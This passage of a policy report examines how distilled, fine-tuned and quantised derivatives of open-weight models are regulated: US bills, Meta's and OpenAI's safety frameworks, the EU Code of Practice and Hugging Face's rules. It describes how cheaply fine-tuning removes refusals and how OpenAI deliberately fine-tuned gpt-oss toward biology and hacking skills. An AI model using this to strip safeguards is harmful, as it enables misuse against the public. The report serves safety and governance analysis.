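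The main bill in Congress is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to a page on a bill-tracking site (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). 虎嗅网 reported in July that the full House had passed it, but this seems to be a mistake. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

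As introduced, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer that purpose from the volume and timing of requests, their focus on particular skills, and the coordinated use of several accounts. Anthropic used similar signs to identify the campaigns it described in February.

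The bill would set the following process in motion:

- Within 180 days of enactment, the State Department would have to identify foreign firms that had carried out such attacks and foreign networks that sold them fraudulent accounts.
- The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the Commerce Department would publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks.
- A government committee would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations.
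- The president could freeze offenders' property in the United States and block transactions involving it.

The Entity List vote covers only attacks that take place after the State Department finishes its assessment. The first vote is due within 210 days of enactment, so if the department used its full 180 days, that vote would cover only about a month of new attacks. The power to freeze property also covers earlier attacks.

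The Center for Data Innovation considers the definition too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that companies can change those terms often, and describes a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Other suggestions include a public summary of the evidence against each firm on the list and explicit protection for open-source work and safety research.

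A simpler proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, came in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. NIST would first have to separate attacks from the ordinary sharing that helps open models develop. That could answer some of the objections to H.R. 8283, although NIST would still define misconduct by looking at the person making the student model, not at what the model can do.

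### Permission and danger

H.R. 8283 could put a company on a public list for using fraudulent accounts to train a student model on answers from a closed American model. The bill explicitly excludes training that the owner has authorised, even though an identical student model trained on the same answers with permission would have the same knowledge and lack the same refusals.

The bill would also not cover an American company that broke the terms, because it applies only to foreign persons. It would therefore not cover xAI's partial distillation of OpenAI's models, whether or not OpenAI had agreed. The bill protects only closed models, so it would not cover the distillation of an open-weight model either.

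The bill's closest equivalent to a risk assessment is a required study of the economic and national security consequences of successful attacks over the previous two years. Officials could test distilled models as part of that study, but the bill does not require them to, nor does it require the student model's developer to test anything before release. Because the study covers past consequences, it might also appear long after people had downloaded the weights.

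Supporters can reply that preventing unauthorised distillation is a safety measure, because it leaves fewer dangerous models to assess. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the bill would also close a way round chip export controls. According to Johnson, Representative George Whitesides thinks each month of delay gives the United States another month to build safeguards. The argument is reasonable if distillation contributes a lot to the accused firms' progress. If they can get similar results from open-weight teacher models or their own reinforcement learning, the delay will be short, and someone will still need to test the models.

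### Trade sanctions and countermeasures

According to Zhou, the US had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was already on the list. It still released a model that NIST called the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports in a joint investigation with the House committee on competition with China.

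The Entity List can make it harder for a developer to buy American chips for its next model, but it does not recall weights that people have already downloaded, which limits its value as a safety measure. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Listing the company would not make anyone responsible for testing the stripped version.

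Sanctions could also prompt the countermeasures China has threatened. The House investigation mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. This might slow the models' spread, but it could also make them harder for American testers to examine.

### Bans based on ancestry

Procurement law, which controls what the government buys and uses, addresses derivatives more directly. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* describes a provision already in force that restricts AI from DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would cover many more Chinese developers and restrict models derived from theirs.

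According to Zhou, section 1651 of that bill covers models substantially derived from restricted ones through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. Section 1651 is still only a proposal, but its list is broader than the derivative provisions in any of the state laws. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version that the full House passed with the one that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved.

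The test under section 1651 would be the model's ancestry. The Pentagon might still have to reject an Alibaba model that Medway had fine-tuned to be much safer, but section 1651 would not bar it from using a version of Sequoia from which Medway had removed the refusals. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which had Chinese teacher models, could also be barred, depending on which developers supplied the teachers and how officials interpreted "substantially derived".

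Such a ban makes sense if the concern is hidden behaviour that ordinary tests might miss, since traits can pass unnoticed from a teacher model to its student. It is a poor substitute for assessing other dangers, because a model's country of origin does not show whether it will help with an attack. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced in October, would extend the approach to software that companies build on Chinese models and sell to the federal government.

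Another bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. It comes closer to requiring some assessment, because the government could publicise those risks credibly only if it tested the Chinese models or relied on someone who had. The government has already begun such work, including the tests of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, and did not first have to prove that Moonshot distilled anything.

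## How developers' safety frameworks treat changes made after release

American law rarely requires anyone to examine a particular modified model, so the main check is often what the original developer chose to do before release. Large developers describe these checks in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot fix problems later, so before release it has to allow for what other people might do to the weights.

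Meta and OpenAI have both published safety frameworks and released open-weight models under them. Both accept that a developer should test what an attacker could turn an open model into. But Meta's framework and OpenAI's main study of its open model contain little about the versions other people make after release.

### Meta's conditions for open release

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Meta rates the risk of each of its most powerful models before adding safeguards. A model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe that Meta has described in advance, such as a small group with little skill making a known biological weapon. Meta will release a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to "moderate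 or lower".

The first version, from February 2025, had a stricter rule for models rated high, which was "Do not release". But its main standard, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, was harder to meet than the new one. More models therefore meet the new version's standard, and Meta has a way to release them.

How hard Meta tests a model depends on how it plans to release it. For a closed service, it considers attackers who can only send in text. For an open-weight model, or a service that lets customers fine-tune, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Meta says it may fine-tune any model during testing. If it is considering publishing the weights or selling fine-tuning, its commitment is firmer: "we will engage in domain-specific capability training", which means training the model in a dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do.

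The rules on hacking show why the extra training matters. Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate over ten attempts stays below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and can stop there. If attempts are independent and the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

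A model that succeeds in 8 per cent of single attempts scores 57 per cent on this measure, and one that succeeds in 13 per cent scores 75 per cent. A small gain from fine-tuning could therefore push a model above the threshold. Meta would then treat the model as high risk and hold back its release until Meta had run more realistic tests, such as an attack on a company network with standard defences.

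As an example of what it would accept for a riskier model, Meta gives a test about biological weapons on which the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent under typical attacks. These figures are of little use for published weights, because training on ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals. However, Meta does require safeguards to withstand attacks that are realistic for the type of release, which for open weights include further training.

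A strict reading of this would stop Meta from publishing the weights of any model it rates high risk for biology, because no known safeguard survives enough fine-tuning. Meta has some room to argue otherwise, because it may consider the cost of an attack and how hard it is to get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. The need for a laboratory is a stronger barrier than the cost of fine-tuning, which is a weak one.

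### Changes that Meta makes and changes by others

Meta presumes that a minor modification, including minor fine-tuning or adding tools, has "the same risk threshold as the underlying model". The modified version needs at least equivalent safeguards, but Meta publishes a new report only after a larger change, such as one that materially raises dangerous capabilities. It also promises to update a report if a model is involved in a major incident or moves from a closed service to open release.

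This presumption is sensible for capabilities, which a little fine-tuning seldom changes much, but less safe for refusals. If Meta fine-tuned a model on harmless text, as Medway did with Alder, the result could keep its parent's rating after losing much of what had justified it. The requirement for equivalent safeguards should prevent that if somebody checks that the safeguards still work.

None of this covers Medway itself. Meta's framework applies to models that Meta is developing for deployment. Meta monitors malicious hacking "across our products", and its incident programme accepts outside reports, so it might hear about a dangerous derivative of one of its models. Meta doesn't promise to look for or test such derivatives.

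The framework does not mention distillation either, although an open-weight model is a convenient teacher because anyone can read its token probabilities. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) contrasts Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have lobbied Washington for help against large-scale distillation. A safety framework would instead need to address whether a student model could learn the teacher's dangerous skills without also learning its refusals.

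### The release of Muse Spark Open

Meta had to apply its rules to a powerful open model in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces an 816-billion-parameter model, the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, built for programming and other long tasks. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the model came with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Meta expected people to modify it.

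Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) rates the previous version as high risk before mitigation, though not for loss of control. Meta released that model after adding several layers of protection that it judged sufficient to reduce the risk. Any layers that ran outside the model would not help with Muse Spark Open.

Three things could explain the change between July and October. Meta may have found that version 1.2 was less dangerous than 1.1 in the relevant subjects, perhaps because it was trained differently. It may have concluded that the safeguards inside the model were strong enough for open release, which would be surprising given how such safeguards have fared in other models. Or it may have changed its rules. Meta says it assessed the model under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework"; that name does not appear in the April document and could refer to its successor.

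The announcement doesn't settle this, because it doesn't mention the capability training that the April framework requires before an open release. Meta reports that the model met the thresholds for release, had additional safety training because its weights would be open, and showed strong safeguards. For details, it refers readers to the model card and a full evaluation report that was not yet published. People could download and modify the model before that report was available. Meta should have published the report first, because an open release can't be reversed.

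Meta also promotes running the model on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per weight, 816 billion parameters would fill about 1,630 gigabytes, so a home user needs a version with roughly 10 bits per weight or fewer. Another company, Unsloth, offers compressed, or quantised, copies on its Hugging Face page *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, including a 4-bit one. Many people will therefore run a quantised derivative from the start, and Meta's results will apply to it only if it behaves much like the original.

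Meta relied on less direct evidence for a smaller open model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. The model's card rates it moderate or lower in all three areas, but marks the ratings for hacking and loss of control as "inferred". Inferring them may be reasonable for a model far weaker than others Meta has tested. Meta chose not to publish the weights of its strongest model, Muse Wonder, citing security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

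### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has published a much fuller account of how it tested an open model before release. Its Preparedness Framework classes a model as High capability if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help with making a known biological threat. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

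In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is far more than the few dollars it takes to remove refusals. The team used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, so few real attackers could have done better at that stage.

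They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while its general abilities stayed intact. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser and a mixture of public, internal and synthetic material, aimed partly at the laboratory skills where it was weakest. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges, with access to a command line and a browser, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

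The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High capability. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the closed model. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
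|---|---|---|
| Unwritten biology know-how | 1 point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Written questions on stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Outside tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser |
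| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

A test of the released model can be misleading. On the written questions, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the human experts' baseline. It still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols, even with training aimed at that skill.

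Fine-tuning for hacking achieved very little. The original model had not refused the challenges, so there were no refusals to remove, and its mistakes were mostly general, such as poor use of time and tools. Wallace and colleagues estimate that a 75 per cent success rate on the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but they would attract attention on a live network.

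OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence, concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### The outside review and the limits of the test

Outside experts reviewed the method before OpenAI finished, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR believes OpenAI fully addressed five of the urgent ones, for example by repeating a flawed biology test and showing how much of a low score came from refusals.

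The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI did only in part. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. This is a serious gap because o3, the model used for comparison, was itself close to High capability. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts' baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Outsiders can see that fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3 or weaker, but they have to trust OpenAI's judgment that o3 was safe enough.

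METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its review before publication. METR says it made one material change at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison with an unpublished draft, and did not alter its conclusions. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

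OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker. This limit, stated in a footnote, is the most important one for a chain of derivatives. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights for others to build on. An attacker could start from the start-up's model and benefit from an investment that no attacker would have made alone. Testing only gpt-oss cannot show how dangerous the start-up's version would be.

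Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other reasons why the test may not have reached the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they did not try to put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. They left out AI self-improvement, one of the framework's three risk categories, because the model was not close to High capability in it.

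The team also found that reducing biology data in pre-training had made little difference. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. This was much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues removed whole categories of documents, so the two results are compatible. Casper and colleagues take them as a sign that the effect of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it.

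### Whether anyone has repeated the test

No developer has published a clear repeat of the gpt-oss test on a later leading open model. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only example they knew of. Meta promises something similar in its framework, and its forthcoming report on Muse Spark Open may include such a test.

OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that the company made to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI did not intend people to chat with them, but it tested how safely they behaved in conversation because anyone with the weights could use them that way. This is a good precedent for considering uses the developer did not plan, but OpenAI was running ordinary safety checks on finished models, not trying to make them as dangerous as possible.

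Cost is one obstacle to repeating the full test, which assumes an attacker with a budget in the millions. A small developer may be unable to match that budget or find the necessary experts. A company may also be reluctant to fine-tune its model for the worst case because the result could show that it should not publish weights it has already spent heavily to train.

| Question | Meta's framework (April 2026) | OpenAI's gpt-oss release (August 2025) |
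|---|---|---|
| Does the developer test the model as an attacker could modify it? | Yes: "will engage in domain-specific capability training" | Yes, for biology and hacking |
| Does open release need stricter evidence than a hosted service? | Yes, unless the service offers fine-tuning | In practice, yes: the worst-case test was an extra step |
| Does it monitor other people's derivatives? | No specific promise; monitors "across our products" | The study describes no plan to |
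| Does it treat distillation of its model as a risk? | Not mentioned | Not tested |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025 and Meta publicly declined, but providers that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

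The chapter treats modification as part of the original developer's assessment. When testing a model, signatories must draw out as much capability as likely attackers could, and fine-tuning is one of the listed techniques. They must also consider how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and choose safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as clever prompts, taking into account how they release the model. For an open-weight model, this suggests a test like OpenAI's, although the Code does not prescribe one.

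Signatories also have to keep monitoring a model after release. Some of the suggested methods, such as collecting feedback and watching code repositories and public forums, would work for open weights. A developer could notice a popular uncensored version this way but could not withdraw it.

The Code requires less of signatories when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, a provision that often suits derivatives. The signatory must know the earlier model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests, must not create materially different ways for a catastrophe to happen, and must have no known differences, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk. If these conditions hold for a given risk, the signatory need not bring in independent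 outside evaluators to assess that risk.

Quick capability tests would not detect that a modified model no longer refuses requests its parent refused. The condition about known differences should cover such a change, but only if someone has checked for it, so a careful signatory would test refusals before relying on the parent's assessment.

This shortcut has conditions, unlike Meta's presumption, but most modifiers cannot use it either. The chapter applies only to providers, and few modifiers reach the one-third limit, so most derivatives get no assessment under the Code, full or shortened.

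### The case from marginal risk

When OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would advance the frontier of open models, it was relying on marginal risk, the difference that a particular release makes:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

If an attacker can already download a model that is just as useful, publishing another changes little. Wallace and colleagues say they gave the comparison with existing open models more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because little can be done about an open model after release. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, but would not substantially advance the frontier.

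This is a sound way to think about a near-copy of an existing model, and it avoids blaming a developer for harm that would have happened anyway. OpenAI's comparison was cautious in one respect, because the team fine-tuned its own model for the worst case but tested rival open models without such training. With the same training, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have seemed to make less difference.

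The argument depends on what "available" means, though. A closed model is less available to an attacker than an open model with the same skills, because its owner can monitor use and close accounts. Because gpt-oss was level with o3, it was below OpenAI's threshold if o3 was. But only the comparison with open models could show that attackers already had the same help.

Two open models with equal test scores can still differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune, how easy it is to run and how often it makes things up. Meta presents Muse Spark Open as easy to customise and small enough to run on two desktop machines. Both qualities benefit honest users but would also help an attacker, and a comparison of test scores would not include them.

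In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark reports an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. Two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute sees the gap as a short time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

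Releasing a model that matches the best open model does not change how long defenders have to prepare. Releasing a more capable one shortens that time, even if a rival would eventually have caught up. If Northgate publishes a capability three months before anyone else would have, the marginal risk includes three extra months of possible attacks and three fewer months for defenders to fix their systems. A developer therefore has a stronger defence for a release if an equivalent model is already public than if it only expects one soon.

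### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of small improvements could bring open models to a dangerous level of capability. Suppose that the best open model scores 50 on a biology test, that a score of 70 would be dangerous, and that developers regard a gain of 3 points as insignificant. Seven releases, each 3 points better than the last, would raise the best score to 71, even though each developer could truthfully report that its own model added little.

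Noise in the tests makes this easier. The uncertainty in some of OpenAI's results was several points wide, so a real gain of 3 points could look like no gain. Each new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next. The gpt-oss results already fit this pattern, since the fine-tuned model scored a few points higher than DeepSeek's model on the outside biology tests and OpenAI judged the difference small.

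The least careful developer has the most influence over this baseline. If one company publishes a capable model with weak safeguards, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3, every other company can argue that its own release adds little risk. Some frameworks have allowed for this argument. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks had changed and saying so publicly. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also allowed weaker safeguards if a rival's model had already created the danger and Anthropic's own model would add little to it.

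By similar reasoning, the EU's Code exempts signatories from the commitment to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain nothing, but each stronger open release ends the duty to protect some closed models.

With a fixed baseline, developers can't use earlier releases to justify later ones. Several of Meta's hacking scenarios depend on whether an attack becomes much cheaper or faster than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so the comparison is always with a world that has no such models. The standard Meta dropped, "uniquely enable", was closer to a marginal test, because a model can hardly be unique if a rival has published something similar.

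One drawback of a fixed baseline is that once a dangerous open model exists, a company that holds back an equivalent one loses business without making anyone much safer. Meta makes a version of this complaint about Chinese competition. Mark Zuckerberg presented open release as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, he also argues that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is dangerous in itself.

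The competitive argument applies to benefits as well as risks. If good open models are already available, a company that counts only the extra risk of releasing another should also count only the extra benefit, such as better performance or an American alternative to Chinese models. It can't fairly compare a tiny increase in risk with everything that open models have made possible.

Using both tests would deal with most of these difficulties. A developer would measure the fine-tuned model against a published limit that does not change when rivals release new models, and use the marginal comparison only below that limit. It would compare its model with the open models available on a fixed earlier date as well as with the latest ones, to show the combined effect of small increases in risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both absolute and marginal risk, but OpenAI has not published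 the numerical limits that outsiders would need to check whether it does so.

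## What model hubs and licences require of derivatives

Northgate's safety framework covers Alder, but most people who use a derivative find it on a model hub. The hub's rules and the original model's licence are often the only terms an uploader sees. Either could require the uploader to name the parent model, describe the changes and test the result, but hubs leave most of this to the uploader, and licences mainly cover credit, commercial rights and forbidden uses.

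### Publishing a derivative on Hugging Face

To publish Alder-Clinic, Medway opens an account, creates a repository (a web folder for one model) and uploads the weights. It can add a model card, a page of text with a block of structured labels at the top. The labels include the licence, the base model and the training datasets, as *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes. Medway can also add test results.

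A model can go online without a model card. Laufer and colleagues found one for only 67 per cent of the 1.86 million models in their 2025 study.

If Medway names Alder as the base model, it can also label the relationship as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge. Hugging Face then links the two models' pages, and anyone can follow these links to build a family tree. Some trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

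The four labels are crude. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Nvidia model that counts as a merge of a Google image model and a Qwen language model. Those two have different designs, so Nvidia can't have averaged their weights and presumably joined them as separate parts. There is no label for distillation, so the developer of a student model can name the teacher model only in the free text.

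Hugging Face does not seem to check parent-model labels closely. Wei and colleagues had to remove entries that listed a model as its own parent before they could draw their family trees of models.

### How many models are derivatives

Wei and colleagues collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026. They looked for a parent in each model's labels and then, if they found none, in other fields such as the settings file that comes with an adapter. They found one for 750,495 models, or 29 per cent. After removing faulty links, they sorted the derivatives by type.

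| Type of derivative | Number | Share of all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 41% |
| Fine-tune | 243,502 | 37% |
| Quantised copy | 124,908 | 19% |
| Merge | 14,455 | 2% |

Some models count under more than one type, so the shares are approximate. Merges are rare, but 14,455 is still a lot for a method that uses almost no training compute.

The 29 per cent is a minimum, because the other 71 per cent includes not only original models but also derivatives whose makers did not name a parent and students trained from scratch on another model's answers. The records do not distinguish between them. The total number of models is also growing quickly. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.92 million on 8 August 2025, so the hub gained about 3,500 a day over the following six months.

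Counts of derivatives for a single model family can differ widely. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. That month Alibaba claimed over 300,000 for Qwen, Fortune (2026) reports. Alibaba may have included models on other hubs or models without a declared parent, but it gave no method, so Hugging Face's count is safer to use.

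Outsiders make most of the quantised copies. Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 copies of its models in GGUF, a popular file format for running models on home computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own report. *Economies of Open Intelligence* looked at downloads of models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. The leading account, with 16.4 per cent of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which mainly republishes other developers' models in compressed form. DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent. Many users therefore get their files from a party that neither developed the original model nor did any training of its own.

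### What the model cards leave out

Derivatives nearly always have a model card, but it is often not very informative. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is, on average, about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", which training software inserts. Such software can record how Medway trained Alder-Clinic, but Medway never tested the model's refusals, so the software has no results to include.

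*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 425 stated a licence. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model. The number of downloads did not predict how much information a card contained on safety and governance. The developer's identity was a better predictor, with Meta and Google writing more than Qwen.

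They also report that 376 of the models had safety-specific fields, but this count is probably too high. The audit searched for keywords, and its list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would therefore count. The 256 cards that matched this category are weak evidence that anyone had considered those risks.

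Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) also audited the hub's records in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They used a standard tool to try to turn the records of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. The compulsory fields were always complete, but they cover little more than the model's identity and the document's format. Fields for limitations and responsible use were often empty. Some of these gaps may exist because the tool can miss information written in ordinary prose.

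*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 per cent had at least one critical field missing or wrong. This figure is less useful than it looks because it groups models with one blank field with models that have no documentation. For safety, the two most important facts about a derivative are its parent and whether anyone tested it after the change. A single score for completeness can hide whether either is missing.

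### Content rules, gates and removal

Hugging Face's content policy bans illegal material, malware, harassment and sexual content involving children, among other things. It does not ban models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues put the number of such models in the thousands, but a more precise count is difficult because the hub has no label for removed safeguards. A search has to rely on words such as "uncensored" in a model's name, and would miss a model like Alder-Clinic that lost its refusals by accident. Downloads are also hard to total because other people republish the same model under new names.

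In 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested how 27 models responded to requests for help with terrorism. Two were community-made models without safeguards, both available on mainstream hubs, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Each test was a single message with no attempt to trick the model, so a persistent user would probably get more.

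Two modified models are too few to represent thousands, but the results fit the earlier experiments on fine-tuning. In the test, models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of the same requests presented as research. A modifier who tests a model only with openly malicious requests could therefore miss much of the damage.

A publisher on Hugging Face can gate a model, so that users must log in, share their contact details and accept any terms before downloading it. The publisher can also approve each request by hand. The gate covers only that repository. If Northgate gated Alder, Medway could get access and then publish Alder-Clinic without a gate, unless Alder's licence forbade it.

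Anyone can report a model to Hugging Face, which can restrict or remove it. The publisher can also delete it. Neither step affects copies already downloaded. When the company Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, other users uploaded theirs. According to figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a repository with that model's name was the second most downloaded of those created in the following year.

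Civitai, a hub mainly for image generators, gives uploaders more control over derivatives than Hugging Face, which leaves such matters to the licence. A model's page on Civitai shows whether others may share merges of it and whether those merges may carry different permissions. Hubs can also set stricter rules than the law requires. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies that could cut off its income.

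### What the law asks of a hub

Under the EU's AI Act, a hub is not the provider of the models it hosts. In the European Commission's example, a company that develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to somebody else's repository is the provider. A model's first upload to a public hub counts as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it.

Medway is far below the one-third limit, so uploading Alder-Clinic creates no provider's duties for either Medway or Hugging Face.

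The Commission's guidelines do not affect other EU laws, some of which impose duties on hubs. The main one is the Digital Services Act, which covers companies that store other people's content. A hub must let people report illegal content and must explain its decisions to the uploaders affected. It is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but can become liable if it learns of it and fails to act quickly. The Act does not allow governments to make hubs monitor everything they store.

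These duties apply only to illegal content. A model isn't usually illegal just because it answers dangerous questions, so Hugging Face might not have to act on a report that Alder-Blend no longer refuses them. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the wider risks of their services. Hugging Face (2026) reports 13 million users worldwide in 2025, so the hub is probably well below that threshold, even though visitors without accounts also count towards it.

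In the United States, hubs that want protection from copyright claims over users' uploads must remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains. The state laws on frontier models impose duties on developers, so a hub has no duties under them merely for hosting a model.

### What licences try to control

Of the 500 models in Chae and colleagues' audit, 61 per cent had a permissive licence, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Anyone may change and republish such a model, even commercially, if they keep the licence text and certain notices. These licences do not restrict what people use the model for or require them to test a modified version.

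Some developers write their own licence terms. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires anyone who publishes a derivative to include a copy of the licence, display "Built with Llama", and begin the derivative's name with "Llama". The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's answers, so it applies to distillation, which the hub's labels don't cover. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission from Meta.

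Llama 4's use policy forbids deliberately removing safety measures. This is one of the few licence terms that deal directly with lost safeguards. It would not cover accidental damage like Medway's, and it doesn't require people who modify the model to check for such damage.

Google's terms for Gemma, as Laufer and colleagues quoted them in 2025, required anyone who passed on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the terms. The terms also banned some uses, including sexually explicit content. Such clauses are meant to bind every later recipient.

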